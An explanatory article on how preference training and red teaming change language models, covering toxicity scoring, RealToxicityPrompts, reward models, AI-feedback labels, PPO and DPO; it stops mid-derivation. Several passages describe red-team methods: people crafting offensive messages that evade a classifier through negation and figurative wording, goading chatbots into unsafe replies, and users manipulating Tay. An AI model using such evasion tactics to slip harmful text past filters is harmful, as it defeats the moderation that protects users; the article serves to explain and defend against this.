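# What fine-tuning on human preferences and red-team data changes in a language model

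## What does a language model do before it is corrected?

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is after any stretch of text. A token is a short word or a fragment of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, developers adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model. Post-training is everything developers train into the model afterwards to change its behaviour. Two practices have done much to shape post-training: training on people's judgements of which answer is better, and paying people to provoke harmful answers so that developers can train the model against them.

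The need for both lies in the pretraining objective. For a text made of tokens x₁ to x_T, pretraining adjusts the parameters θ to make this sum small:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A term in the sum is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token the writer used next. The terms are calculated the same way for a recipe and a racist rant. The sum doesn't depend on what a reader would think of the text or whether anyone should have written it.

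A base model continues offensive text as fluently as any other text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) lists the tokens that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, rates most probable after the words "You are such a piece of". An obscenity comes first, then "work", "trash" and "garbage". This is probably about right as a forecast of how people on the internet finish that sentence, but it is unsuitable in a reply to a customer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Pretraining on conversation instead of web pages does not help much. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) started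 from a chatbot pretrained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit, and they warn that a model which mimics human conversation picks up its offensive language along with everything else.

### The stages after pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pretraining but different text. People write example answers, and the model is trained to predict them token by token. Ouyang and colleagues trained on about 13,000 prompts, going through them 16 times. After one pass the model was overfitting, meaning that its predictions on examples held out of training had begun to get worse. Further passes still raised the ratings that people gave its answers.

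Preference data record which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge marked as better. The rejected answer is an example of what the judge did not want, which a good answer for the model to imitate cannot provide.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Some red teams only measure how easily this happens, while others collect the results to use as training data.

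### Toxicity and its scores

To tell whether any of this works, developers need to measure how offensive a model's output is. They have usually used Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably drive somebody out of the discussion. The service uses a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It scores a short text for toxicity between 0 and 1, with separate scores for insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and a few others.

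Detoxify, an open-source classifier from the content-moderation company Unitary, works in much the same way. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) describes a version that returns seven scores, one for general toxicity and six for specific kinds. Unitary trained its models on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so Detoxify is a less independent check than it looks. The labels in that data depend on a reader's reaction. According to Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, the annotators' instructions referred to comments likely to make "you" leave a discussion or give up on sharing a view.

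Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read a Perspective API score of 0.9 as a 90% probability that the text is toxic, since Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, deny that the score corresponds to any real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalised it against a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Both claims can be largely reconciled if the score is a probability for that half-toxic collection, which it may well be, since nobody encounters such a collection in practice. In a collection where 3% of texts are toxic, the same evidence would give a probability of only about 22%, assuming that the toxic and harmless texts are otherwise of the same sort. Scores are therefore more useful for comparing two models on the same prompts than for estimating how many of a model's outputs are toxic.

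Even the comparison is reliable only if the classifier stays the same, and Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version and found that 49% fewer of them counted as toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark. Soon nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

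### RealToxicityPrompts

Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 prompts that Gehman and colleagues built in 2020 and that became the standard test. Gehman's team took sentences from an open replica of GPT-2's training corpus, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts score as toxic by themselves (0.5 or above). For each prompt, a model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and the test records the highest toxicity score among them and whether any reached 0.5.

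Gehman and colleagues tested five base models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. After a toxic prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was between 82% and 90%. After a harmless prompt, it was between 44% and 60%. The chance that any single continuation is toxic can be much lower. At a constant rate of only 2.7% per continuation, a model would have a 50% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. But a product that answers millions of people would make at least that many tries.

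Gehman and colleagues ran something close to a controlled experiment on where the toxicity comes from. They continued GPT-2's pretraining with the same objective, once on non-toxic web documents and once on toxic ones.

| Model | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 as released | 33% | 88% | 48% |
| After more non-toxic text | 9% | 59% | 23% |
| After more toxic text | 93% | 96% | 77% |

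*Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 (Gehman and colleagues).*

Training with the same objective made the model much less or much more toxic, depending on the text. But the less toxic model still gave a toxic continuation to most of the toxic prompts, so the extra clean text had not erased what the model had learned from the original text.

By Perspective's scores, 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic, or about 340,000 of roughly 8 million. OpenAI excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums when it collected the corpus, but at least 63,000 of the documents had appeared on forums that Reddit later banned or restricted.

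Toxicity depends on the prompt as well as the training text. Without a prompt, a version of the model CTRL set to write in the style of Wikipedia produced much less toxicity than the other four models, but with one it produced nearly as much. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a larger Google model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt. In the dataset's original human-written sentences, by contrast, the toxicity of the two halves was very slightly anti-correlated. This comparison is a little biased against the models, because Gehman and colleagues chose sentences by their overall score, and a sentence can score as toxic when only one half is.

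Many later studies use only a small "challenge" subset of prompts on which each of the five base models had produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Gehman and colleagues counted 1,225 of these prompts. Lee and colleagues give 1,199, the figure now commonly used, and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) still uses about that many. Most of the prompts are either toxic themselves or break off at a point where a toxic continuation is likely, such as after an opening quotation mark or the words "full of". The subset is convenient because a base model fails on it often, so a researcher can see an improvement with few samples. But the prompts were selected because models from 2020 and earlier failed on them, so the failure rate on this subset is not the rate an ordinary user would encounter.

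### What a toxicity score misses

A toxicity score does not show whether a model gives harmful advice in polite language. Suppose a user asks how to persuade an elderly relative to stop taking her heart medication, and the model replies with a warm, well-organised plan. The reply is not rude and would not drive anyone out of the discussion, so it is not toxic by Jigsaw's definition, and a perfect classifier would give it a low score. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers mark harmful advice separately from sexual content, violent content and the denigration of protected groups.

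The score has another weakness within its own subject, because classifiers rely on vocabulary. For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked paid online workers to write messages that the workers found offensive but that an offensive-language classifier would pass as safe. The classifier was trained on labelled Wikipedia comments from the collection also used to train Detoxify. In a sample of 100 successful messages, none contained profanity, compared with 13% of offensive messages that workers wrote without trying to get past a classifier. Negation appeared in 23% of the successful messages, compared with 12% of the others. Figurative language, such as "Snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word, appeared in 19%, compared with 11%.

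Perspective shows the same weakness in both directions. Hartmann and colleagues collect cases where it missed coded hatred and cases where it flagged the sentence "I am a gay man". They also cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. Researchers built ToxiGen to study coded hatred. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as 274,000 machine-written statements that each implicitly disparage one of 13 minority groups.

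The scores still have some value. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 80 of them. Agreement was 88% on human-written documents, so Perspective is somewhat less reliable on model-written text, which is what developers of language models need it to score.

### How the two practices began

Ouyang and colleagues trace preference learning to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, which used human preferences as the reward signal for simple simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers then applied the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to text one task at a time, and Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries in 2020. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the whole range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models, and called the result InstructGPT. The judges' job changed from picking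 the better of two summaries to comparing answers to general requests. Some of those requests are for things that nobody should help with, and for these a helpful answer may not be a harmless one.

Members of the public were provoking chatbots before researchers were. Dinan and colleagues recall Tay, a chatbot whose developers shut it down after users had manipulated it into offensive language. Their own study turned such attacks into a procedure, though the target was a classifier rather than a chatbot. They built the classifier, paid people to write offensive messages that it would miss, retrained it on those messages, and repeated the process. After three rounds of 1,000 messages each, the retrained classifier scored 67.6 on messages of this kind (on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines how many offensive messages a classifier catches with how often the messages it flags are offensive).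 A classifier trained on as many ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. However, on the original Wikipedia comments, retraining lowered the score from 83.3 to 78.0.

Xu and colleagues applied the procedure to chatbots a year later. In their Bot-Adversarial Dialogue task, workers held 14-turn conversations in which they tried to goad a bot into an unsafe reply, and they marked each reply as safe or unsafe as they went. The 5,784 conversations contain 78,874 messages, about 40% of which are offensive. The bots wrote a third of the offensive messages, which is roughly a quarter of everything they wrote. The AI company Anthropic applied the approach to larger models in a 2022 red-team study.

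Both practices are applied after pretraining, partly because they need far less data. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors, 13,000 prompts with example answers and 33,000 with comparisons, while the corpus for GPT-2, a far smaller model than theirs, contained 8 million documents. Cleaning the corpus instead would mean cleaning all of it. Xu and colleagues warn that a model pretrained on offensive language can still produce it even if every later dataset is clean. They also warn that a model never trained on such language might repeat a user's insult, since their models often copied their input.

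Post-training is also easy to repeat. Developers can collect new comparisons of the current model's answers and train again whenever they find new faults, whereas changing the pretraining text requires another pretraining run. Pretraining has to come first, because the model must be able to write plausible answers to a question before a judge can choose between them.

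## How do people's choices between answers become a training signal?

InstructGPT is still a good example of how a person's choice becomes a number to train on, because Ouyang and colleagues described each step, including the screens their contractors used.

### From prompt to label

Most of the prompts came from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying its models. These customers repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and removed near-duplicates and prompts with personal details. At the start they had too few prompts that read like instructions, so they asked the contractors to write some. They sorted the prompts into three datasets.

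| Dataset | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | An order of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

*Training prompts for InstructGPT, as counted by Ouyang and colleagues.*

Developers train a reward model on people's rankings of answers so that it can give any answer a numerical score. The reward model scored the answers to the reinforcement-learning prompts, so nobody had to judge them.

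About 46% of the ranking prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11% asked for ideas. These requests have no single correct answer. Most people would find it hard to write down what makes a story good, but they can say which of two stories they like better.

Suppose a customer asked for a summary of a news article. A contractor (a "labeler" in the paper) saw the request and four to nine answers, most of them from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The labeler first rated each answer separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. Then the labeler ranked the answers from best to worst, allowing ties for those that seemed equally good. The paper's sample screen shows summaries of an article about parrots,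 including one about their understanding of numbers up to six and another about how easily they imitate human speech.

Labelers had to weigh whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, labelers were usually to prefer a more truthful and harmless answer over a more helpful one. They could still choose the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not on a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. The paper prints the evaluation instructions, so readers can easily mistake them for the ones used to collect the training data.

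Putting harmlessness first would have meant training the model to refuse some requests. Ouyang and colleagues left this to later work, partly because different applications would need different refusals and partly because the model might start refusing innocent requests. The rankings therefore probably taught the model little about when to decline. When a user asked for something harmful, the training rule favoured complying over politely refusing. Sensitive subjects also made up only 6.9% of the ranking prompts, according to the team's annotations. For a while labelers marked whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

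Only the labeler's ranking of the answers trains the reward model. The marks and yes-or-no answers are useful for evaluation but aren't part of the training formula. Ranking four answers produces 6 pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. The 33,000 ranking prompts therefore produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, excluding ties, which the researchers discarded.

### From label to score

Training adjusts a model by small steps, so it needs a quantity that can rise or fall a little. "A is better than B" is not such a quantity. The usual bridge is an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item in a contest has a positive strength s, and its chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

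P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, s = eʳ, which keeps it positive whatever the score is. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability that the labeler chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is ahead by 1, 88% if A is ahead by 2, and 95% if A is ahead by 3. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) states the other half of the assumption, that each label is a random draw with this probability, like the toss of a biased coin.

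The reward model is itself a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The model takes in a prompt and one answer, and the number is that answer's score. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their largest InstructGPT, which had 175 billion. Training a reward model of the larger size was sometimes unstable and would have required far more computation.

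Training then makes the labels that people gave as probable as possible under the model. If a labeler preferred answer w to answer l, the loss for that pair is

loss = − log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 0.73. Using natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeler preferred A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeler preferred B. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair, which is a useful baseline for reading published losses.

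The strength of each label's effect on the scores is the slope of the loss, which equals the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler didn't choose. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model gives A a probability of 0.73, so a label for A widens the difference with a strength of 0.27 and a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. If 73 of 100 labelers choose A, the difference settles at 1 because the two effects cancel there (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73).

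The difference between two answers' scores measures how lopsided the labelers' vote would be, not how much better one answer is. If two recipes were identical except for a spelling mistake in one title, almost everyone would choose the one without the mistake, so the gap in score should be large. Two essays on opposite sides of a bitter political question might split the labelers evenly, in which case the gap should be close to zero, even though the essays are very different.

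Giving each answer a single score also assumes that people rank answers consistently. If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A must score 2 higher than C and be preferred to C 88% of the time. But people can prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is friendlier, and C to A because it is shorter. No set of scores fits all three preferences, so training can only produce a compromise between them.

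For a prompt with K answers, Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs:

loss for the prompt = − (1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r_w − r_l)

Shuffling the pairs from all prompts together made the reward model overfit within a single pass through the data, because the same answer kept reappearing in different pairs. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one training step solved this. It also takes less computation, because the model processes each of a prompt's nine answers only once to get the scores for all 36 pairs.

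To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Two labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, which limits how accurate any model can be. If labelers judge independently, a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single labeler's choice between about 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs of answers. The reward models were therefore near the limit or moderately below it.

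### What a comparison leaves out

Adding 100 to the scores of both answers in the example makes them 101.5 and 100.5. The difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss stay the same. Only differences in score are meaningful, and the developer cannot tell from the labels whether an answer is good.

A comparison records which answer the labeler preferred, but not whether either answer was good. This matters most when all the answers are bad. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol a small child can have, and two answers both give a dangerous dose. The labeler prefers the one that also recommends asking a pharmacist. The resulting pair is labeled the same way as a pair in which both doses were right and one answer was a little more careful. InstructGPT's labelers could mark both answers as harmful advice, but the reward model wasn't trained on those marks.

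The shift can also differ from one prompt to the next, because labelers only compare answers to the same prompt. If a poem scores 2 and an answer about tax scores 1, the poem is not necessarily better. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting all the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0. A score above zero then means roughly "better than a contractor's answer, on average". But they used a single shift for all prompts, which cannot correct offsets between prompts.

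*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how far scores can be trusted across prompts. The researchers trained reward models on votes from Arena, a service whose users compare answers from different language models. They then ranked language models by the average score of their answers and compared this ranking with the one from people's votes. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.54 on one set of held-out models and had a median of 0.83 over nine further splits. Stray offsets between prompts would cause mismatches like these, but so would ordinary mistakes about particular answers.

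A comparison also doesn't record why the labeler preferred an answer, whether for its accuracy, its tone or its tidy bullet points. The reward model comes to rely on whatever features of the text predict the labels, such as length. When Driss and colleagues used some standard selection methods to cut their training data sharply, the remaining comparisons were skewed towards longer answers, and the loss on held-out comparisons rose steeply. They suggest that the reward model had begun to use length as a shortcut. Training a language model on such a reward model's scores can amplify the shortcut.

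A developer could ask labelers for reasons, or for absolute marks, as OpenAI did. But marks depend on how strict a labeler is, so one person's 5 can be another's 6. Comparing answers cancels out each labeler's strictness, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Who gives the labels now?

Anthropic still pays people to compare answers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, lists three jobs for crowd workers: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Preference selection is the job InstructGPT's contractors had, and adversarial testing is another name for red teaming. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from a month earlier, has the same wording. Neither card's passage on crowd workers gives the number of workers or comparisons, or the labelling instructions. Outsiders can learn far more about how OpenAI collected preferences in 2022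 than about how Anthropic does it now.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, prepared for the EU market, lists preference data on both text and images, used for reinforcement learning. Anthropic may also train on chats where a user pressed a feedback button or otherwise gave permission, and on its employees' use of internal models. A thumbs-down has an advantage over a comparison because it marks a particular answer as bad. Anthropic also used synthetic data from language models, including some of its own unreleased models, but it does not specify whether any of them supplied preference labels.

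Developers of open models often use AI feedback, which means preference labels or scores given by a model instead of a person. Melikidze and colleagues name Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 as examples. Several language models answer the same prompt, another model scores or ranks the answers, and the developer keeps one preferred and one rejected answer. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used no judge. They paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and labeled the large model's answer as preferred, without a person or model reading the pair before training.

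The main reason for the change is cost. Melikidze and colleagues call manual annotation prohibitively expensive to scale, and Driss and colleagues call model-made labels cheap and human ones expensive. Neither paper gives a price per label, so it is hard to say how many model labels a developer could buy for the price of one human label. That number surely depends on the subject, since a physician's time costs more than a crowd worker's, while a model costs about the same whichever of them it replaces.

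Labelling fewer pairs also saves money. Melikidze and colleagues draw answers from a pool of 30 language models. A reward model estimates how good each answer is and how uncertain that estimate is, and the system picks two answers that may differ widely in quality. A judge, which in their experiments is a large language model, then compares them. They report results that match or beat those of older methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. It is a little surprising that widely differing pairs work well, because the loss barely changes the scores when the reward model already predicts the outcome. But a judge is less likely to get such pairs wrong, and a clear contrast between a good and a bad answer also seems to help when the pairs are used to train the final language model.

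### Are a model's labels as good as a person's?

Driss and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge 155,577 pairs of answers that Arena users had already judged, excluding ties. Gemini chose the same answer as the user 68% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other slightly more often, 72.6% of the time, although they were screened contractors working on different prompts. On this evidence, a model's label predicts one person's choice nearly as well as another person's label would.

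In a test by Driss and colleagues, a large number of model labels did not replace a smaller number of human ones. They trained a small reward model on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels, and on both together, then measured the loss on held-out comparisons. The human labels alone gave the lowest loss. The Gemini labels alone did poorly, and adding them to the human labels gave no improvement.

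The likely explanation is that Gemini's errors are systematic rather than random. Random errors would cancel out as the number of labels grew, and 110,000 labels would be plenty. But if a judge consistently favours long answers, for example, more labels only train the reward model to favour them more reliably. Driss and colleagues prove something similar for linear regression, a much simpler setting, where even tiny systematic errors in the labels can leave a false pattern that further training on a few good examples does not fully remove. Another explanation is that the test comparisons rely at least partly on people's judgements, which gives an advantage to training on people's judgements.

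The Gemini labels became useful once the researchers multiplied the loss on each comparison by its own weight instead of treating every label alike. They train the reward model for a while and measure its loss on a small set of trusted comparisons. Then they calculate how that loss would have changed if each training comparison had counted slightly more or less, adjust the weights, and repeat. With these weights, Gemini labels alone came much closer to human labels alone, and combining the two gave the lowest loss. But the trusted sets contained thousands of comparisons, largely from experts or demanding users, so the method still needs careful human judgement, though less of it.

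Human labels also vary in quality. A reward model trained on all 155,577 Arena votes had a loss of 0.663 on science, mathematics and coding comparisons, many of them labelled by qualified annotators, while giving every answer the same score would produce a loss of 0.693. The votes of ordinary users therefore carried very little information about which technical answer was better, at least for a reward model this small. Weighting reduced the loss to 0.557, which corresponds to giving the right choice a probability of about 57% each time instead of 52%. Driss and colleagues also mixed in up to 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or manipulators. These could make the reward model worse, especially when there were few genuine votes, and weighting repaired the damage in almost every case.

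### Written principles

A model that compares answers needs instructions, as a human contractor does. In instructions that fit on half a page, Driss and colleagues told Gemini to choose the response that better satisfies the user's intent, based on five criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and detail, and creativity where it applies. Gemini reads these criteria, the prompt and the two responses, then returns "A" or "B". This choice goes into the same loss as a human label.

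Written principles shape the signal by setting the criteria the AI judge uses to compare responses. If a developer adds the sentence "prefer the response that is less likely to help someone commit a crime", the judge can relabel every pair overnight, and a reward model trained on the new labels will score criminal advice lower. InstructGPT's labelers also worked from written principles, but OpenAI revised its instructions during the project and needed training sessions and a shared chat room to settle how labelers should interpret them. Asking 40 people to judge hundreds of thousands of pairs again would not have been feasible.

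Omissions are more serious because the principles are easy to change. None of Gemini's five criteria covers harm. If a user asked for a convincing phishing email, a judge that strictly followed the criteria would pick a detailed, creative email over a refusal. Gemini might still choose the refusal because of its earlier training, and the reward model would then learn a principle that the researchers never wrote down. The criterion of depth and detail may also favour long answers, even when users don't want them.

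Anthropic calls its written principles for Claude a constitution, and it calls its method of training on a model's judgements under such principles Constitutional AI. Anthropic says the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5 aimed to produce an assistant that behaves in line with the constitution's values. The model's card describes training only briefly, and it does not explain how the constitution's text becomes labels or scores, or which parts of the work rely on the constitution and which on crowd workers.

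A principle can also guide how a model writes an answer, rather than how a judge chooses between answers. Melikidze and colleagues tell each model in their pool to follow one principle, picked at random from helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, so that the answers vary. If all the answers to a prompt were much the same, the judge would have little basis for choosing between them, and its label would be close to random.

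## How does the training signal change the model's answers?

Once developers have a reward model, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's scores become unreliable when the answers are very different from those it learned from. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning.

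### The objective

For a given prompt, let q(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and let p(y) be the same probability for the model in training. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over the prompts:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β × Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The first sum is the expected reward, the average score of the answers the model would give. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p has moved from q. It is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and positive otherwise. The number β is how many points of reward are subtracted for each unit of divergence.

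Even a small KL penalty matters, because any particular long answer is very improbable under the starting model. Suppose that model gives a certain 100-word answer with probability e^−100. A model that always gave this answer would have a KL divergence of 100 from the starting model. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, so the penalty would be 2 points of reward, which is enough to discourage a model from giving everyone the same high-scoring reply. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate the results of several values of β, and the ratings were poor at 0 and at 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

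### One training step

Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and makes the better ones more probable. Developers use it because they cannot directly calculate how a small change in the parameters would change the score, since the model picks each token by a random draw and the reward model scores only the tokens drawn. InstructGPT's developers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

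Each training step began with 512 customer prompts. The language model wrote an answer to each, and the reward model scored the finished answers. The training program then subtracted a KL penalty token by token, lowering the reward for tokens that had become more probable than in the starting model and raising it for tokens that had become less probable.

A score of 1 is good on a prompt where the model usually gets 0, but bad on one where it usually gets 3. PPO therefore uses another model, the value function, to estimate the final score from each partly written answer. The advantage is the actual score minus this estimate. Training makes the answer's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

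PPO also uses clipping to limit how far one batch of answers can push the model. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. With InstructGPT's settings, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12 if the token's advantage is positive, and decreases below 0.08 if it is negative. The advantages apply to answers written before the update, so a large change to the model would make them out of date. Clipping only removes the incentive to go further, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so an update can still overshoot. Small changes can also add up, since four increases of 20% more than double a probability. The KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model.

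Ouyang and colleagues split each batch into eight groups of 64 answers and updated the model once on each group. The updated model then wrote answers to a new batch of prompts. Training went through about 500 batches, so each of the 31,000 prompts came up about eight times. For the largest model, this stage used 1.6% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining.

### Why InstructGPT kept training on web text

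PPO alone made the model worse at some standard language tasks. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 39.9 on French-to-English translation, and the PPO model of the same size scored 26.6 (on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations). On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, GPT-3 scored 69.8 and the PPO model scored 52.0.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a third term to the objective, the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text, multiplied by 27.8. Each update now pushed the model towards both higher-scoring answers and better prediction of web text. Training used eight pretraining examples for every answer and took twice as long. The scores recovered to 36.8 and 69.9, and labelers liked the answers about as much as before.

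Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient, β, a hundredfold, to 2, on their smallest model. The reward fell sharply, and the lost skills still did not fully return, probably because the penalty is calculated only on the model's answers to the training prompts. If hardly any of those prompts ask for a translation from French, the model can get worse at French with almost no increase in the penalty.

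Developers drew the added text at random from GPT-3's training data, so they were still training the model to continue any toxic passages in the sample. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering this text as a possible improvement.

### The ideal solution

Leave the web text aside, and suppose that training could set the probability of every answer freely. The objective then has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines, following earlier work. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into something to make as small as possible:

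Σ p(y) log( p(y) / [ q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The values in square brackets don't add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities:

p*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence of p from p*, minus log Z. Log Z depends only on the starting model and the rewards, so training cannot change it. The divergence is smallest when p equals p*, so in the ideal solution each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

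Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel and the model has only three possible replies.

| Reply | Reward | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 1 | 0.50 | 0.806 | 0.924 |
| Evasive | 0 | 0.30 | 0.178 | 0.075 |
| Insulting | −2 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0.0009 |

*Probability of each reply before training and in the ideal solution.*

At β = 1, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 2.72, 1 and 0.135. Multiplying the starting probabilities by them gives 1.359, 0.300 and 0.027. Dividing each result by their sum, 1.686, gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β squares each multiplier, which makes the insult much rarer, though a million replies would still contain about 900 insults.

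The best solution still includes some insults. At β = 0.5, a model that was always polite would score 0.65, a reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of 0.35, while the mixture in the table scores 0.69. However bad an answer is, allowing it at a low enough rate reduces the KL penalty more than it reduces the reward, because the slope of p log p becomes infinitely steep as p approaches zero.

The ideal solution therefore reweights the answers that the starting model could already give, and it reduces none of their probabilities to zero. If two insults have the same score and one was ten times as common as the other before training, it still is afterwards. Comparisons leave an arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores, but it cancels because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor.

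But a nonzero probability can be extremely small. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a three-point gap in reward divides the odds of the insult relative to the polite reply by e^150, or about 10^65, so nobody would ever see that insult. If a model trained with such a low β still insults people, the formula is a poor explanation. More likely, the reward model scored some insults too highly, or training stopped well short of the optimum the formula describes.

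### Where real training falls short

Training can score only the answers the model writes. In eight tries at a prompt, an insult with a probability of 0.20 will probably turn up once or twice. An insult with a probability of 0.0009 will almost certainly not turn up, so scoring those eight answers does not directly lower its probability. Training therefore does less to reduce an answer's probability as the answer becomes rarer, even if the ideal solution would make it far rarer.

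The derivation also assumes that each probability can change independently, but a language model calculates all of them from the same parameters, so making an insult less probable after one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts. This is often useful. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although both were a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. It can also make the model worse at other tasks, which is probably why translation skill declined under PPO.

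Finally, PPO does not find the best solution the model could represent. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 to finish film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence. PPO achieved less than their own method at every level of divergence, even when they gave PPO the true reward. PPO can also fail outright. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their two smaller models without web text, every run above a certain learning rate (the size of each update) diverged.

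### Training on the comparisons directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, uses the ideal solution in reverse. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( p*(y) / q(y) ) + β log Z

The predicted choice between answers w and l depends only on the difference in score, so β log Z, which is the same for both, cancels:

P(w beats l) = σ( β log( p*(w) / q(w) ) − β log( p*(l) / q(l) ) )

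The reward no longer appears in the formula. DPO puts the model in training, p, in place of p* and adjusts it to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, with the same kind of loss that trains a reward model:

loss = − log σ( β log( p(w) / q(w) ) − β log( p(l) / q(l) ) )

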